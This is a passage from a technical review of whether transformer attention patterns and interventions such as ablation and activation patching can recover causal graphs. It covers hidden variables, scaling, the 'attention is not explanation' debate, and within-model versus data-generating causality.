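The transformer's accuracy changed little across noise distributions, or when the variables had unequal noise variances. Unequal variances did reduce the accuracy of DYNOTEARS, which fits a graph by continuous optimization, and of TCDF, which uses a convolutional network with attention.

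The amount of data mattered more. On simple linear data, the established methods could do well with few samples, while the transformer kept improving with more samples and generally outperformed them on large nonlinear datasets. The transformer also needed much more data when a series switched between many regimes, each with its own graph. Wang and colleagues suggest that a flexible model may rely on spurious correlations when it has too little data for the number of regimes. Giving the model each sample's regime reduced the data it needed.

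To tell reliable arrows from doubtful ones, they also ranked each target's candidate parents by relevance score in every sample, then computed the mean and standard deviation of each candidate's rank across samples. True parents tended to rank higher and vary less. When targets had different numbers of parents, using these two figures to choose arrows across the whole graph gave better results than taking the same number of top-scoring candidates for every target.

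Some measures of recovery fall as graphs grow, even if the readout distinguishes true arrows from false ones equally well. A 2025 study read causal graphs from the embeddings (internal vectors) of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, and found that average precision fell as the number of features increased. Average precision is higher when a ranking places true arrows near the top, and a random ranking scores about the share of candidate arrows that are true. If each feature has two parents and every ordered pair is a candidate, that share is 22% with 10 features and 11% with 20. Part of any such fall may therefore reflect the lower baseline.

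### Hidden variables

Suppose position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, each of which copies it with probability 0.9, and position 1 is missing from the data. Positions 2 and 3 then agree with probability 0.82. If the two possible values are equally common, the visible data have the same distribution as if position 3 copied position 2 directly with probability 0.82. A readout that links positions 2 and 3 reflects a real dependence, but neither position is the other's parent. No amount of visible data alone would allow a readout to distinguish the two cases.

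The error is milder if the hidden position lies between two visible ones. In a chain from 1 to 2 to 3 with position 2 hidden, position 3 attends to its grandparent, position 1. The resulting arrow skips a step but still points from an ancestor to a descendant.

Inaccurate recording can also partly hide a variable. Suppose the correlation between neighbors in a two-state chain is 0.8, and one parent's recorded value is wrong 20% of the time. The recorded parent's correlation with its child drops to 0.48, while the grandparent's is still 0.64. A pairwise score would then rank the grandparent above the parent. If every position were equally inaccurate, all the correlations would shrink by the same factor and the parent would still rank first.

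The hidden-tree experiments of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, where attention linked leaves on the same branch, are an extreme case, since every parent was missing.

The conditional exogeneity assumption of Wang and colleagues allows some hidden variables. A hidden shock that affects only one variable at one time step satisfies it, but a hidden variable that affects one series now and another two steps later may not, because the first series then helps predict the second without causing it.

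In one set of experiments, the transformer's F1 fell as the number of hidden variables grew, because the model learned spurious links. F1 fell less for established methods that favor graphs with few arrows. The spurious links are a drawback of good prediction, since a model that minimizes forecasting error should use any past value that helps, including one that merely shares a hidden cause with the target.

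Wang and colleagues could recover much of the lost accuracy by passing the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a causal discovery method that allows for hidden variables. The resulting graphs were substantially more accurate than the transformer's own. Starting from the transformer's arrows also greatly reduced the number of possibilities L-PCMCI had to search. But a search limited to those arrows can't restore a parent that the transformer missed.

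Effects within a single time step cause similar errors, because the transformer predicts all variables from past values only. If one variable affects another immediately, the first variable's past can look like a direct cause of the second. Wang and colleagues again used a second method, which started from the transformer's arrows between time steps plus every possible arrow within a step, and produced a more accurate graph.

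### Attention readouts at larger sizes

The evidence for reading graphs from attention covers a much smaller range of conditions than the evidence for gradient attribution:

| Study | Conditions for attention readouts | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, one parent | 20 positions | accuracy at other lengths, at other levels of randomness, or with hidden tokens |
| Cheng and colleagues | recovered graphs with up to 10 positions | accuracy at 100 positions, or with hidden tokens |
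| Wei and colleagues | different numbers of examples | a systematic test of sequence length, randomness or hidden tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | long lags, nonlinear data, changing regimes | attention accuracy by number of variables, noise type or number of hidden variables |

In the central fixed-graph result, Nichani and colleagues found strong attention to parents throughout their 20-position graphs, but they did not report how accuracy changes with graph size. We can't infer from this what happens with 99 candidates, when the parent's entry must exceed the others by a larger margin and training takes longer to produce that margin.

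Larger graphs are harder to recover in full, even when the accuracy for each arrow stays the same. If a readout finds each parent with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it recovers all 19 arrows of a 20-position chain 83% of the time, but all 99 arrows of a 100-position chain only 37% of the time.

A model trained on short sequences can't be applied directly to longer ones. With one-hot position embeddings, the position block for 20 positions has no row for position 21, so a larger fixed graph requires a larger block and new training.

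## Does the attention pattern show what the model uses, and is a recovered edge causal?

A head can attend strongly to a position without the prediction depending on what it reads there. A model can also solve a structured task while its attention shows no structure. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and measure the effect on its output. This shows how the model works, but not whether a recovered edge represents a causal relation in the process that generated the data. That conclusion requires assumptions about the data, which hold by design in the planted-graph experiments.

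### Solving a structured task with uniform attention

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers that generate correctly nested brackets of several types. The string [()] is correct and [(]) is not. Computer scientists call the set of correct strings a Dyck language. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unclosed bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

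Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language, at any length, with attention that is uniform everywhere. It can work like this:

1. The first layer finds each bracket's depth, meaning how many brackets are open around it. Averaging +1 for every open bracket and −1 for every closed one gives the depth divided by the length, and a marker at the start of the sequence supplies the length.
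2. In the second layer, each open bracket contributes a vector in a direction reserved for its type and depth. Its closing partner contributes the exact opposite, so matched pairs cancel in the average.
3. A multilayer perceptron reads what is left, which is the list of unclosed brackets, and picks the deepest.

With the start marker, the string `( [ ] [ ]` has six tokens, and the last position gives each a weight of one sixth. The two square pairs cancel, leaving one sixth of the vector for "round bracket at depth 1". Layer normalization removes the factor of one sixth, and the remaining vector determines that the round bracket is the only one the model may close. The value vectors encode the nesting, and the attention pattern would be the same for any other string of this length.

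This also works in practice. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of each model, the models reached over 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training didn't favor the obvious solution either, which is to attend to the last unclosed bracket. Models with two layers and one head per layer all predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not attend to that bracket, and their attention patterns changed with the random starting weights. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a 16-bracket string was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. Restricting the first layer to pass on only bracket type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24, so a tightly constrained architecture can make the pattern much more repeatable.

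The disentangled models of Nichani and colleagues are also tightly constrained. They have no perceptron, whereas the general bracket construction uses a six-layer one to unpack the average. With uniform first-layer attention, their second layer could compare only running averages, so it couldn't count which value follows which. Their standard transformer does contain a perceptron, so other solutions may exist besides the graph-shaped attention that training happened to find.

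### Patterns that mislead

A pattern can also show structure that the model doesn't use. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy bracket strings, so that the output at each position is the input at that position. One four-layer model did this with over 96% accuracy. Its second layer attended to particular bracket types, its third layer attended to closing brackets, and its fourth layer never attended to one type of bracket. Copying requires no parsing, and the residual stream already carries each token to the output without any attention, so these patterns are not evidence of a parsing algorithm, though it would be easy to read one into them.

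A one-layer model attended only to closing brackets while copying with over 90% accuracy. In another model, with four layers, some heads had the same uninformative pattern, and others attended to the current position, which helps with copying. These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often such patterns occur.

Reading a graph from the weights has the same problem. Whatever the query and key matrices are, setting the output matrix to zero removes any effect of attention on the model's output. Wen and colleagues also prove a less trivial case, in which two transformers made by deleting weights from the same large random network can compute different functions while sharing any one chosen weight matrix exactly. So a position block that matches the graph doesn't by itself show that the model uses the graph. In the disentangled models, the other two matrices add evidence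 by showing that the second layer and the output use what the first layer copied.

### An older dispute

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before anyone planted graphs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. They put a single attention layer on top and tested two conditions that should hold if attention explains a prediction.

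If attention shows which words a model uses, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. Kendall's τ measures this agreement, and is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On movie reviews, τ was about 0.44. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

Changing the attention weights often barely changed the prediction, though it should have if the weights explained it. For one negative review, weights on entirely different words gave the same output, and shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

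Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. This made it easy to find different weights that barely changed the output, since an average movie review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one wrong.

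"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes checking first whether a task needs attention at all, because attention doesn't explain a model's predictions if the task doesn't need it. Forcing uniform attention lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for classifying news articles.

They also gave the trained attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. On a similar anemia task, though, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the original ones.

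Some of these objections apply to planted graphs more than others:

- **Mixing before attention.** A recurrent network has already blended each word with its neighbors when attention reads it. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that keeps words separate, τ rose to about 0.67 on movie reviews and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on the sports posts. First-layer attention in a transformer also reads unmixed tokens, so this objection applies mainly to later layers.
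- **Freedom to choose other weights.** A position block has to work for every sequence and every transition matrix, so it has far less freedom than weights chosen for one review.
- **Attention that isn't needed.** The single-parent task generally does need it, because uniform first-layer attention leaves the model on the unigram plateau. The star graph is an exception, as is a chain in which the model only has to use the current token.

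The remaining objection is that an attention pattern's agreement with a graph, or with a gradient score, is a correlation. It doesn't establish that the model would predict differently if the head stopped attending to the parent.

### A graph outside attention

A trained transformer can also store a graph where reading its attention patterns would not reveal it. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths through a directed graph. The graph's nodes are token values, and the graph stays the same throughout training. Each training sequence lists the source, the target, and then a path from one to the other.

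In one-layer, one-head models, nearly all the attention went to the second token, which names the target. A causal graph read from this attention pattern would therefore have an arrow from position 2 to every later position. These arrows reflect a real dependence, since each step of the path depends on the target, but they would be the same whatever graph the paths came from.

The graph was in a matrix that combines the feed-forward layer with the direct route from a token's embedding to the output. It has a row for each current node and a column for each possible next node. A second matrix, from the attention layer's value weights, records which nodes have appeared on paths to each target. In the simplified model that Wang, Shen and colleagues analyse, adding one row from each matrix gives the scores for the next node.

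Suppose the graph has arrows from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The model is at A and the target is D. If both matrices contain 5 for a recorded pair and 0 otherwise, the calculation is:

| Next node | Arrow from A | Seen on paths to D | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.987 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.007 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 |

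The model goes to B. Attention fetched the target, and the feed-forward route supplied the arrows.

Gradient descent fills in the first matrix because it always lowers the entry for a step that never occurs from a node seen in training, but stops lowering the entries for steps that do occur. With 100 nodes and 120 embedding dimensions, the large entries in the trained matrix matched the real arrows. With more nodes than dimensions, the match was less exact, but almost all real arrows still had large entries.

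The second matrix was less complete. It recorded a node as leading to a target only if the two had appeared together on a training path, so the models did much worse when they had to join pieces of several paths.

### How to test what a model uses

Three kinds of intervention can test whether a model uses an edge. **Ablation** removes a head's output, usually by replacing it with zero or an average. **Activation patching** replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different input. **Moving the attention** forces a head to attend to a chosen wrong position without otherwise changing the model.

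The two-layer circuit makes exact predictions for these tests. Take a long sequence from the sun-and-rain matrix, and suppose that the second layer picks out matching positions sharply. The model's probability of rain should then be:

| First-layer head | After rain | After sun |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the parent | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Moved to the grandparent | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Moved to an unrelated position | 0.25 | 0.25 |
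| Ablated | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the head attends to the grandparent, the model estimates two-step transitions and predicts 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. Ablating the head leaves the second layer with nothing stored at any position to match against, so it averages over the whole sequence and predicts the overall frequency of rain. If a model's attention matched the graph but its predictions barely changed under these interventions, it would be getting its information some other way.

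Moving attention is the most specific test because the circuit also implies which moves should leave the prediction unchanged. In the six-token example (rain, rain, sun, rain, sun, rain), the circuit predicted rain with probability 0.75. Moving position 4's attention from its parent, position 2, to position 1 should change nothing, because both hold rain. Moving position 5's attention from its parent, position 3, to position 4 should lower the probability of rain to 0.60. Position 5 would then store rain, so its own value, sun, would count as following rain.

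Patching results are harder to read. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, score a patch by how much of the difference between two runs it restores:

(patched output − original output) ÷ (other run's output − original output).

A score of 1 means the patch reproduces the whole difference between the two runs' predictions. Suppose the other run has rain at position 3 instead of sun, which raises the circuit's prediction from 0.75 to 0.81. If we copy only the first-layer output at position 5 from that run, position 5 stores rain and the prediction falls to 0.60. The score is about −2.7, although the head is doing exactly what the circuit requires. Changing position 3 has two opposing effects, because it is both a child of position 1 and the parent of position 5, and the patch transfers only one of them. A negative score therefore doesn't show that a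 head is unused or harmful.

Ablation results can also be ambiguous. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies with apparently opposite results. In one, the heads whose removal hurt performance most were usually not the interpretable ones, while in the other, most of the heads that survived pruning had recognizable roles. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the remaining heads stayed fixed in the first study but could adapt through further training in the second. An ablation measures how much the existing model relies on a head, but another head might be able to learn the same function with further training.

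### Interventions on trained models

Mohammadpour and Franke patched attention in their models of hidden common causes, which had two layers with one head each. In all 45 models, one layer had concentrated attention and the other had diffuse attention. Patching the concentrated layer's output recovered a large share of the difference between two runs, patching the diffuse layer's recovered almost nothing, and patching both recovered no more than patching the concentrated layer's alone. The rest passed through the residual connection around the attention layer, which recovered 0.469 of the difference by itself. The concentrated layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14, so a readout that always uses the first layer would have picked the wrong one in almost a third of the models.

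The patches show that these models use the concentrated head, but its attention pattern depends only on position, so it doesn't contain the causal graph. When two tokens of a group of three have appeared, the head combines them with roughly equal weight, whichever is the cause. The token embeddings encode which token plays which role, with causes and effects in different directions.

If a readout drew an arrow from the first token of each group to the second, only a third of the arrows would run from cause to effect, because the tokens come in random order. Another third would run from effect to cause, and the rest would join two effects that don't influence each other.

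In TabPFN-2.5, a later version of the pretrained model for tables, Gupta and colleagues found two heads with equally concentrated attention, only one of which had much effect on the output. They gave the regression model, which has 18 layers with three heads each, data in which the target is a × b + c. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was using entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is in one place and 1 means it is spread evenly. Two heads in the first layer scored about 0.22. Ablating one changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of any other head, while ablating the second had almost no effect.

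The patching results differed from the ablation results. All three heads restored similar amounts at their best layers, between 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations, and the head that mattered most in the first layer under ablation restored the most in the seventh under patching. Ablation tests whether the model can do without a head, while patching tests whether the head's output is enough to restore part of the prediction. Patching everything at a layer restored nearly the whole prediction at every depth, which confirms that the information is there but doesn't help locate it.

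On a second dataset, where the target is the square of the sum of 50 features, the same head again had the largest ablation effect, but this time near the end of the network. Gupta and colleagues used only two artificial datasets, so they can't say whether that shift reflects the difficulty of the task. Still, the first-layer result is a direct reason not to infer use from a sharp attention pattern.

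### What "causal" means for a recovered edge

Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish two meanings of "causal". Within-model causality concerns what happens inside the transformer, such as whether a head's output changes a prediction, while behind-data causality concerns the process that generated the data. Ablation and patching address only within-model causality.

They argue that the work of Nichani and colleagues does not separate the two, because attention follows dependencies between positions and the designers of the task made those dependencies the true generating process. They describe that process as one where each token depends on the token a fixed distance back. This description fits a chain but not the random graphs, though the criticism holds for both. Training finds the earlier token that is most informative about each position, and three features of the task make that token the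 cause.

The first is a **known order**. In the sun-and-rain chain, sun followed by rain has probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, and rain followed by sun has probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The chain has the same statistics read backwards, so we can't infer the direction of an arrow from the data. The causal mask sets the direction, always from earlier to later. This is correct when causes come first, but a sentence can mention a wet street before the rain that caused it.

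The second is that **every parent is visible**. Suppose a barometer reading comes before the day's weather, and both depend on air pressure, which isn't recorded. Pressure is low half the time, and the barometer is right 95% of the time. Rain follows low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1. The chance of rain is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77 after a low reading and about 0.14 after a high one. A transformer trained on these pairs should attend from the weather to the barometer, and the readout would wrongly make the barometer a parent of rain.

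That edge is false, because forcing the needle to "low" would leave the chance of rain at 0.45. But every test on the model would support the edge. Ablating the head would make the forecasts worse, and patching in a high reading would lower the predicted chance of rain from 0.77 to 0.14. The model does use the barometer, which is appropriate if its task is to predict.

The third is that the researchers **know the generator**, although the model sees only passive data, meaning sequences produced without interference. If we reran the generator for the five-position graph with position 3 changed from sun to rain, the chance of sun at position 5 would drop from 0.9 to 0.3, and position 4 would be unaffected. A planted arrow is causal in that sense. Attention patterns can reveal the arrow, but we know what an intervention would do only because someone wrote the generator.

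Even a model that has learned the distribution perfectly may not have enough information to identify causes. Mohammadpour and Franke use a task in which a hidden variable causes two effects. The same probabilities can come from a chain in which the first effect causes the hidden variable, which then causes the second effect. They therefore say that their setup can't recover the variable's precise causal role, even though their models track its value.

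### Conditional-independence tests on attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, argue that one can recover causal structure from an ordinary pretrained transformer's attention matrix for a single input, even when some causes are hidden. Their method uses the last layer's attention to test which tokens are independent of each other once other tokens are known, rather than treating large weights as causal arrows.

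The argument starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own independent noise. Substituting the equations into one another gives every variable as a sum of noise terms, with weights that add up the effects along all directed paths. An attention layer similarly outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues match the two, so that attention weights play the part of total effects and the values play the part of the noise. The method then has three steps:

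1. Multiply the attention matrix A by its own transpose. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the result, AAᵀ, is the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs.
2. Turn the covariances into correlations, and then into partial correlations, which measure how two tokens are related when others are held fixed.
3. Give these to an existing causal discovery algorithm, which removes the link between any two tokens that some set of other tokens makes independent, and orients the remaining links where it can.

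Suppose three tokens have the attention weights (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Token 3 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2, so raw attention doesn't favor either as its parent. The correlations are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 between 2 and 3, and 0.41 between 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.58 = 0.41, the partial correlation between tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero, so the method removes that link and keeps the other two. It can't orient them, because a chain in either direction would give the same correlations as token 2 being a common cause of tokens 1 and 3, so it outputs a set of possible graphs.

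Their theorem states that the true graph belongs to this set under several assumptions:

- A structural causal model generated every training sequence, possibly a different one for each sequence.
- Each token is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are known, and the data contain no other, accidental independences.
- The last layer's output at each position uniquely represents the token at that position.
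- The transformer predicts accurately. Rohekar and colleagues expect errors in the graph where it doesn't.

The step to AAᵀ assumes that different tokens' values are uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues justify this partly by the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many terms look Gaussian but doesn't imply that two tokens' values are uncorrelated. Two occurrences of the same word, for example, could easily have similar values. A linear causal model can be built for any valid covariance matrix and any order of the variables, so finding one that fits isn't informative. The causal interpretation therefore depends on the assumption that the outputs have the same independences as the process that generated the tokens.

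Their reading of attention also conflicts with the one that works for planted graphs. On a chain of three positions, the ideal first-layer head has attention weights (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying the matrix with these rows by its transpose gives a correlation of 1 between positions 1 and 2, and 0 between position 3 and both others. The method would therefore leave position 3 unconnected, even though position 3 attends only to its parent, position 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a head that copies parents doesn't represent each position's own token. But there is no single correct way to turn attention into a causal graph, because the weights are direct links in one model and total effects in the other.

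In their experiments, Rohekar and colleagues used the learned graph to explain predictions. The language model BERT had classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and they used the graph to search for a small set of words whose masking would change the classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, their method needed 3.53 words on average, compared with 13.14 for a search guided by raw attention and 6.41 for an improved version of that search. They also tested a film recommender by removing the films their method chose from a user's history. The new top recommendation tended to be a film already high on the original list, so the explanation was fairly specific to the original top recommendation.

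These are good results for finding inputs that the model relies on, which is causality within the model. Reviews and viewing histories have no known causal graph, so the experiments can't confirm that the links between words or films are right. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), a later paper with Rohekar as its contact author, examines whether transformers trained on Othello and chess games capture properties of the structural causal model behind a sequence of moves. The rules of these games are known exactly, but they determine which moves are legal, not why a player chose one.
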